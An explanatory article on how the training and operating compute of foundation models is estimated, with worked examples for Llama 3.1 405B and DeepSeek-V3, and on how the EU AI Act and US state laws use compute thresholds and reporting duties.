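# Reporting the computing power used to train and run foundation models

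## What training compute and operating compute are

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. Operating compute is the computation used to run finished models, for customers or inside the company that built them. Both terms are used mostly about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a few companies spend billions of dollars a year building and running them. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written training compute into AI rules since 2023. Developers mostly keep their figures secret, so much of what outsiders know about them is estimated.

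### The units

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The totals for AI models are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures speed, the number of these steps a chip can perform in one second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, about a thousand A100s would take a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

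In practice it would take far more of them, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. A training run's utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that it achieves. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a measured utilisation of 21 per cent in the main stage of training EngGPT2, a fairly small language model.

A GPU-hour is one chip (a graphics processing unit, the kind that does most AI training) running for one hour. Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, and developers can log GPU-hours easily. But the unit measures time, and chips differ in how much work they do in an hour. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a peak speed for Nvidia's H800 at which it could perform about three times as many operations in an hour as the older A100. Adding up GPU-hours from different chips therefore requires a conversion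 rate.

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training is the process of finding good values for them. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model reads or writes as a unit. One of Meta's Llama 3 models has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, a ratio that *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) calculates as about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Adding parameters or tokens increases the FLOP required, but in some architectures the model uses only a small share of its parameters, called the active parameters, to process a given token.

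### From first experiments to daily use

Developers begin work on a new model with experiments, training small versions to see which ideas work at larger scale. They also generate synthetic data (text that existing models write for new ones to learn from) and sometimes train whole models that they never release. For Moshi, a speech model whose makers kept detailed records, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found that designing the architecture and tuning the training settings took 71 per cent of the compute, while training the final models took less than 4 per cent.

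Commercial figures show a similar pattern, though they measure spending rather than operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running its models. Only about $0.5 billion, or roughly 7 per cent of the total, went on final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released. The estimate is approximate because it relies on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. Denain and Wu then examined two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final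 runs do, so a count in FLOP would probably give final runs a somewhat larger share.

The next step is pre-training, the first large training stage. The model predicts each next token in a very large body of general text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Pre-training *EngGPT2* took about 235,000 GPU-hours on A100s and 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Two shorter stages, which trained the model to handle longer contexts, added about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

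A pre-trained model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant, so developers post-train it. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. When the reward comes from people's judgements of the answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) describes this method as sometimes running continually alongside the model's ordinary use. Post-training EngGPT2 took about 4,000 GPU-hours and 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, under 1 per cent of the model's total of 5.7 × 10^22. Utilisation fell well below 10 per cent because the model had to generate text step by step, which chips do inefficiently.

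That small share was typical for a while. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1 per cent of pre-training compute in the usual case and up to 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. Assuming a small share is less safe for models that reason at length before answering, because developers train that ability largely through reinforcement learning. Outsiders could tell little about how much extra training went into OpenAI's first reasoning models, and Epoch AI's estimate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent of the underlying model's training compute.

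Preparing a model for release also takes some computation. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) places safety validation and release optimisations between fine-tuning and the point where users get the model. Safety tests consist largely of running the model and examining its output. Training can continue after release, because developers train updated versions from the same base, ranging from light revisions to nearly new models.

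Once a model is trained, running it to produce output is called inference. Each token takes a little computation, so the total grows with use. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* treats a model's lifetime compute as a one-time amount for training plus an amount for inference that is proportional to the model's total output. A small model that has trained for longer can match the quality of a larger one while using less compute per token, and past a certain volume of output this saves more compute than the extra training used. The Llama 3 model trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter is an example of such deliberate overtraining. A developer that expects many users therefore has a reason to raise training compute to lower operating compute, and each figure is hard to interpret without the other. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference across all its models from August to December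 2025, when GPT-5 was its flagship.

Customers account for only part of this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The computation behind those agents counts as both operating compute, because finished models are running, and R&D compute, because the work they do is research. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning also blur the line, since both use a great deal of inference for training.

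The phrase "training compute" is ambiguous. People often use it to mean only the compute for the final training run, which can change in the opposite direction from the total used to develop the model. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included.

### Why training compute came to interest regulators

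The first reason is a set of regularities called scaling laws. As compute, data and parameters grow together, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, and models with lower error tend to be better at practical tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a rare series of these error figures from inside a developer. On OpenAI's own test data, the error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and below 0.8 for recent models, which have made striking advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which point on the curve. For regulators, the scaling laws suggested using compute as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that varies with one that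 is hard to measure. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk. They also concede that each correlation is loose, and call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

The other reason is that a frontier run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and it is hard to assemble those cheaply or out of sight. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. According to the company's own disclosure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's total capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Much of this hardware belongs to cloud companies that rent it out, and Heim and Koessler argue that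 these companies could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A developer can also estimate the compute for a run before starting it, which gives a regulator time to act. Because cost rises in step with compute, a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

### What the figures are for, and who might receive them

The most established use of a compute figure is to decide which models a rule covers. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models above 10^26 operations. For this purpose, precision matters only near the threshold. A developer whose model is at a tenth of the threshold can misestimate its compute by a factor of three and still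 judge correctly whether the law applies.

Developers also report computing power to inform the public. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he wanted to correct a widespread overestimate. He gave no figure for any individual model, but his statement is still relevant to judging the pace of AI because it implies that much of the recent progress came from better methods rather than larger training runs.

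A compute figure can also show how a developer divides its computing power among uses such as serving customers, research on more capable models, and safety. The total size of a training run matters little for this purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of the compute for its AI research and development went to safety work in a sample week in July. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company cautioned that the percentage is an imperfect measure of effort because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A full account requires sorting every GPU-hour into a category. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates such an account with an invented developer that devotes 64 per cent of its compute to capabilities research and 19 per cent to serving customers, with 7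 per cent standing idle.

A company could give any of these figures to a regulator in confidence, to an auditor, or to the public. Confidential reporting lets an authority apply a threshold without telling competitors how efficiently the company trains its models. An auditor can also inspect the logs behind the figure, which few developers would make public. Publication lets outside researchers compare companies and test official claims, but it also informs rivals. Pachocki and McCandlish both acknowledged this drawback when they released their companies' figures, and both judged publication worthwhile anyway. A scheme can also serve more than one recipient. Dean and Larsen would have the company publish the shares, the method behind them, the rates it used to convert between chips, an analysis of possible mistakes with an estimated error rate, and descriptions of a random sample of its projects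 outside capabilities research. A third-party auditor would then verify the disclosure.

People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about who should report what:

- Heim and Koessler want training compute to serve as an initial filter, which picks out models for closer examination and leaves the choice of safety measures to tests of what those models can do.
- Critics of compute thresholds reply that a capable model can fall below the line, and would have regulators look at capabilities directly.
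- Others would regulate the company and not the single model, with its size or its research spending as the test.
- Advocates of publication hold that governments and citizens cannot judge the pace of AI while the numbers stay inside a few firms.
- Those who prefer confidential reports answer that a regulator can do its job without giving competitors the same information.
- Dean and Larsen regard the division of a developer's whole computing power as the figure to report, because it could show whether a company that promises to slow down has in fact moved its chips to other work.

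## How a compute figure is calculated

Developers have two standard ways to calculate training compute. They can multiply the number of operations the model's design requires per token by the number of training tokens, or they can work out how many operations the chips performed during training. The arithmetic is simple either way, but getting the inputs and deciding which computation to include are harder.

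### Counting from the architecture

The architecture method rests on one short formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Two occur in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. The chip multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. The other four occur in the backward pass, when the training program traces the prediction error back through the model, layer by layer. At each layer, the program calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a large model from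 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists the same three calculations for each layer, one forward and two backward.

When a developer freezes a parameter so that training doesn't change it, that parameter requires four operations instead of six, because the program can skip the adjustment. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. This matters when, for example, a developer adds image understanding to a finished language model and trains only the new parts.

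The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in the text. This computation grows with the length of the text as well as the size of the model, but the omission is small for texts of ordinary length. Erben and colleagues found a difference of about 6 per cent between the formula and a fuller calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. Nvidia's benchmarking notes for the same model list 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one training sequence, which is 9 per cent more than the formula gives for 8,192 tokens. A developer that trained mostly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would need the fuller calculation.

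### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

Training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

A compute figure is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they actually achieve. The number of chips multiplied by the hours they run gives the GPU-hours, which are then multiplied by 3,600 because chip speeds are per second. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is harder to determine. According to Erben and colleagues, it usually falls between 20 and 60 per cent when developers train language models, so an outsider who has to guess it can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

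This method works for any kind of training, including kinds for which nobody has written a formula, but it cannot separate activities that run on the same chips. It also misses computation on hardware the developer does not control, such as when the developer pays to use another company's model to produce training data.

The two methods are also less independent than they look. Nvidia gives the usual formula for utilisation, which divides the number of operations the model needs for one batch of text by the product of the time the batch took, the number of chips and their peak speed. That number of operations comes from the architecture, so a hardware estimate that uses such a utilisation figure already contains an architecture estimate. If the developer has miscounted the operations per batch, both totals will be wrong in the same direction.

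### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient first example because it is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The architecture method then gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total.

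The hardware method starts with the 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips listed in Meta's model card (the technical summary published with a release). The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format for which Meta measured utilisation. At that speed throughout, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta measured utilisation of 43 per cent on 8,192 chips, 41 per cent on 16,384 chips, and 38 per cent in the stage that used very long texts. Multiplying the peak total by the lowest and highest of these gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

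The hardware result is 10 to 25 per cent higher than the architecture result. Attention accounts for some of the gap. Interruptions probably account for little of it. Meta recorded more than 400, mostly caused by faulty chips, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures lowered utilisation by only about 1 per cent. The logged hours may also include work outside the main run, such as fine-tuning. If the figure of 3.8 × 10^25 is right, the chips averaged about 35 per cent of their peak over all the logged hours.

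Mistakes about what a figure covers can matter more than any of this. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that the 405B model took 39.3 million GPU-hours. That is Meta's total for three models of different sizes, and using it would raise the hardware estimate to between 5.3 and 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The same report said the model was trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta's scaling-law experiments had indicated that number for a model of 402 billion parameters, but Meta trained a slightly larger model on fewer tokens.

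### DeepSeek-V3 and active parameters

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain a large number of separate blocks, the experts. For each token, the model scores the experts in a layer and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, along with any that handle every token. The others do no arithmetic for that token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the calculation is:

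6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times the correct figure, because it would include operations that the chips did not perform. The European Union's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, 10^25, lies between the two figures.

It is easy to make the mistake of using total parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, give the short formula with total parameters, but only for some dense models. For other models, a developer has to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which for a mixture-of-experts model depends on active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data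 that compares the training compute of several open models, also uses active parameters. Its largest mixture-of-experts model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. With 17 trillion tokens, that comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all the parameters would give 4 × 10^25 and incorrectly put this model, too, above the EU threshold.

An outside calculation supports the smaller figure for DeepSeek-V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied its own cost formulas to the model's published design and predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported.

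### How number precision changes the estimate

Chips work faster on less precise numbers. Nvidia lists the H100's peak for 8-bit numbers at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice the 16-bit figure. Anyone using the hardware method therefore has to know which formats the developer trained in. To train DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek ran most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format and kept a few sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at higher precision.

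DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If the two chips have the same peak speed and utilisation was 50 per cent, the figure the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the total is 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP using the 16-bit peak and 9.9 × 10^24 using the 8-bit peak. The second total is almost exactly the EU threshold, but the architecture method gives about a third of that, 3.3 × 10^24. The chip hours match the architecture method's result only if utilisation was 33 per cent of the 16-bit peak or 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. A utilisation percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says which peak it refers to.

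The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their numerical format. Erben and colleagues recommend the same because, they say, a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. When the same chips run operations in several formats, they would use the peak speed of the least precise format, while accepting that this may overstate the total.

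They are less consistent about BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. For such models, they suggest lowering the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16. They derive that number from a comparison in which the simpler operations used about a thirty-eighth of the energy. But under the rule that all operations count equally, an operation that uses less energy still counts as one, so the adjusted total would no longer be a count of operations.

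### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI data to compare the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, though this varied considerably between models. They propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use an average. They recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product) in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex, but the choice hardly matters for estimates this close. For Llama 3.1 405B, the geometric mean of 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 is about 4.1 × 10^25.

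The Commission lets developers choose any method, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the true amount lies within 30 per cent of the estimate they report. The margin exists partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training is complete. It usually doesn't affect whether a model is above or below the EU threshold, but if the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true amount could be on either side. If the two methods typically differ by a factor of 1.4, a developer could satisfy the rule with an estimate from one method and find that the estimate from the other lies outside the margin.

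One of the Commission's examples suggests that guessed utilisation can produce far larger errors. Model H is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that trained for 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the architecture formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any model in *UberWeb*'s comparison. The description appears to fit Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* calculates 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the Commission's figure. Utilisation may have been much lower than the Commission assumed, or the chips may have spent part of the time running larger models that helped to train the small one.

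### What belongs in the total

Both formulas can be applied to any stretch of training, but they don't determine which stretches to add up, and the law gives only general guidance on this. The AI Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. A recital (an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law) says that this covers activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

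In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission turned this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Developers apply this rule when determining whether a model falls into the strictest category. For models outside that category, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

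Erben and colleagues, whose study does not represent the Commission's position, start from a narrower test. They count computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's state at that moment. The two sets of rules agree on most items but differ over synthetic data and combined models.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
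|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including samples the developer throws away | Does not count if other models could learn from the same data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Does not count | Does not count if other models could learn from the same data |
| The model's own attempts during reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
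| Training a separate teacher or reward model | Does not count | Does not count, unless the two models train each other |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | Does not count if people's lessons are the only benefit | Does not count |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Does not count | Does not count |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from several finished models | Counts the training of all of them | Counts only the largest |

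#### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The Commission illustrates its rule on synthetic data with a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer could not have picked the 10 without them. Under the formulas, generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, because it requires only a forward pass, while training on it takes six. If the samples are equally long and the same model generates them and is trained on them, generating the 100 takes more than three times as much compute as training on the 10. A developer that counted only the tokens it trained on would report less than a quarter of the total.

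Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data if other models could learn from the data equally well. They compare it with human-written text, whose production nobody counts, and note that an auditor can hardly tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. They also worry about treating companies differently depending on whether they generate data themselves or buy it. The Commission's rule covers private data from any source, but a company that buys a dataset may be unable to find out how many samples the seller discarded. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the Act's recital names synthetic data generation, which makes their exclusion hard to reconcile with the law.

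The two approaches converge again in reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training material. The study's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017 that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself. The program searched many possible continuations to choose each move, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. The search counts under the two-question test because the positions it produced suited the program at that stage of its training and would have been much less useful to a different program.

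AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case and far from a general-purpose model, but language models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning also generate long attempts before each update. Applying the usual formula only to the tokens in the training data can therefore greatly underestimate their training compute. The hardware method automatically includes the compute used to generate these attempts, as long as they ran on the developer's own chips.

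#### Teachers, judges and other auxiliary models

Developers often train one model with the help of others. A teacher model may supply answers for a smaller model to imitate (distillation), or a reward model may score answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission does not count the compute used to train either kind of helper model. However, the answers a teacher generates seem to count as synthetic data if they stay private.

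The second case study by Erben and colleagues covers Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. One stage of its training used direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The institute collected answers to a set of prompts from outside models and its own. Another capable model graded the answers, and the institute paired useful ones with less useful ones. During training, the program compared how likely the model was to give each answer with how likely a frozen copy of it was. Each token therefore requires six operations per parameter for the model in training and two for the frozen copy.

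The stage trained a 405-billion-parameter model on about 150 million tokens. This took roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/80,000 of the compute used in the model's original training, but the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The authors would count the computation of both the model and its frozen copy, whose output is of no use for training another model. They would leave out the computation used to collect and grade answers, because others could reuse the results.

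They considered adding a share of the compute used to train the outside models, but rejected the idea. They argue that even with complete records, nobody could work out how much of a teacher model's training compute had passed into the student. Any compute total therefore omits the teacher's training compute, so a model that has learned from a much larger one can have a small figure.

Erben and colleagues would limit paperwork by letting developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20 per cent of total compute. They chose 20 per cent because the estimates are uncertain by about that much. Tülu's preference training would fall far below this threshold. Because stages that use little compute can still improve a model noticeably, Erben and colleagues would also let the regulator demand an account of any technique.

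#### Discarded runs

Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained a series of small models, at compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, to find out how large the final model should be. The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the final model doesn't include this compute. The Commission's rules don't require it to, because only what Meta's researchers learned carried over to the final model. The same goes for failed experiments with synthetic data.

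What to count is less clear within a single run. If training becomes unstable, the developer may return to an earlier saved version and repeat part of the work. The hardware method includes the discarded work unless someone subtracts it, while the architecture method counts it only if someone adds the repeated tokens. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back while training V3. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. The Commission also exempts this repeated work, so a developer that starts from raw chip activity has to subtract it.

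#### Fine-tuning and inherited models

Fine-tuning counts under both sets of rules. Erben and colleagues estimate from Meta's paper that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1 per cent of pre-training compute, which is typical. For R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, they cite an estimate that post-training took about 20 per cent of the compute, a shift they say they would not have anticipated a year earlier.

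The Commission includes the compute used to produce any parameters that a developer takes over from existing models, whether the developer uses them as a starting point or merges several models into one. A company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B therefore begins its count at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta published. If the original developer has not published a figure, the company has to estimate it without inside information.

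The two sets of rules differ most when a developer combines models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Adding up their compute gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, or 10^25 FLOP, because they expect the combined model to draw mostly on abilities the separate models already have. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute, and say that regulators might then have to add up all ten.

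### Proposals for a standard method

Developers can choose a method and, to some extent, what to include, so two companies can report different totals for very similar work. Industry groups have asked for a common standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, issued measurement guidance in 2024. Erben and colleagues based their own guidance on it and say the Forum's version represents a consensus among several of the companies. They found that it needed additions to cover everything the word "cumulative" in the AI Act might include.

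*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the Commission's draft that appears in the German parliament's lobby register, also criticizes the lack of a standard method. It calls on the EU's AI Office to support international work on one, so that European rules do not diverge from practice elsewhere. In the meantime, it asks that companies be allowed to use any sound estimation method they can explain, and the final guidelines largely allow this.

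The submission also asked the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mix and cannot isolate the compute used to generate the portion they do use. The Commission kept the requirement for private synthetic data. Because the count includes discarded samples, developers do not have to separate the samples they used from those they rejected. But large developers use the same stores of data for many models, so they still need records of which generation job supplied data for which model.

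A standard would make companies' totals easier to compare, but it would need regular revision. A rule written around pre-training in 2023 would have missed most of the changes that came with reasoning models. Erben and colleagues also warn that every exclusion gives developers an incentive to move work into the excluded category. They therefore count anything that contributes directly to parameter updates by default, and require a reason for leaving it out.

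### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known confusion over what a training figure covers was about money. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. When R1 drew worldwide attention to DeepSeek in January 2025, many commentators quoted this number as the cost of developing the company's AI and compared it with the far larger sums American companies were spending.

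The figure is the 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Pre-training lasted less than two months on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. According to the report, the amount covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and uses the assumed rental price in place of what DeepSeek spent on the chips, so it does not show the company's full spending.

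The GPU-hour figure for V3 also leaves out the training of a model in the R1 series, from which V3 learned to reason during post-training. Someone repeating the work from scratch would have to train that model too. The omission is still legitimate for a figure about one run, and the Commission's rules would also allow it.

DeepSeek did not publish its total research spending in the report, but other companies' accounts indicate the possible scale. Final training runs made up about 12 to 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at the two Chinese developers that Denain and Wu examined. If DeepSeek's share was similar and its final run cost $5.6 million, all its R&D compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $45 million. This is only an illustration, because those shares describe whole companies over a year, and DeepSeek may have worked quite differently.

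*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is informative only if both amounts cover the same stages of work. It also attaches DeepSeek's figure to a March 2025 version of V3, but DeepSeek had calculated that figure by December 2024, so it cannot include any later training. Llama 3.1 405B allows a fairer comparison. At the same $2 an hour, its 30.84 million GPU-hours would have cost about $62 million, 11 times DeepSeek's figure. The architecture method gives nearly the same ratio, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP against 3.3 × 10^24. DeepSeek's final run was cheap for a model of that quality, mainly because so few of the model's parameters were active for each token.

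## What laws and codes require developers to report

A law can use training compute as a threshold, so that developers have to calculate their total to know whether the law covers them. It can also require developers to report the figure. The European Union does both. California, New York and the main bill before the United States Congress only use compute as a threshold, so a company can comply with all three without telling anyone how much it used.

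| Rule | Threshold | Must the developer give a compute figure? | To whom and when | Does the public see the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | About 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | Yes | EU AI Office or national authorities, on request | No |
| EU AI Act, notification | More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes, to two significant figures | European Commission, within two weeks | No, but the Commission must publish a list of the models in the strictest category |
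| US Executive Order 14110, models (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not expressly | Federal government, on an ongoing basis | No |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked January 2025) | 10^20 operations per second | Yes, the cluster's capacity | Federal government | No |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | No | Public report when the model is released | No figure required |
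| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | No | Public disclosures and a state office, from January 2027 | No figure required |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 text) | More than 10^26 operations | No | Public report when the model is released; company registration with the Commerce Department | No figure required |

### The two European thresholds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that offers the model in the EU under its own name. American and Chinese companies have the same duties as European ones and must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. One of its recitals mentions models with at least a billion parameters, but the Act sets no compute threshold for this category. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the European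 Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text.

Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It raised the threshold after deciding that several of its smaller example models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. The threshold is only an indication. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be.

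The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model then falls under stricter rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

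The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as belonging to this category. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its number of users and its training compute. If the number of operations is not available, the annex allows the Commission to judge compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training.

### What European providers must hand over

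Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on the model and provide it on request to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for these models) or national authorities. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must keep the documentation current while the model is on the market. A company that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP must therefore record that figure, but may never have to send it to anyone.

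Businesses that build products on the model receive a different set of documents, for which the Act does not list compute. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from both sets of documents, unless the model is in the systemic-risk category. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a standard documentation form. The form has a field for training compute, intended for the authorities and not for business customers.

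A provider must notify the Commission, without waiting for a request, within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before they reach the threshold. Because they book chips long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use, including during any further training after release. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model from the start of pre-training as work on the same model, so later updates add to the same total.

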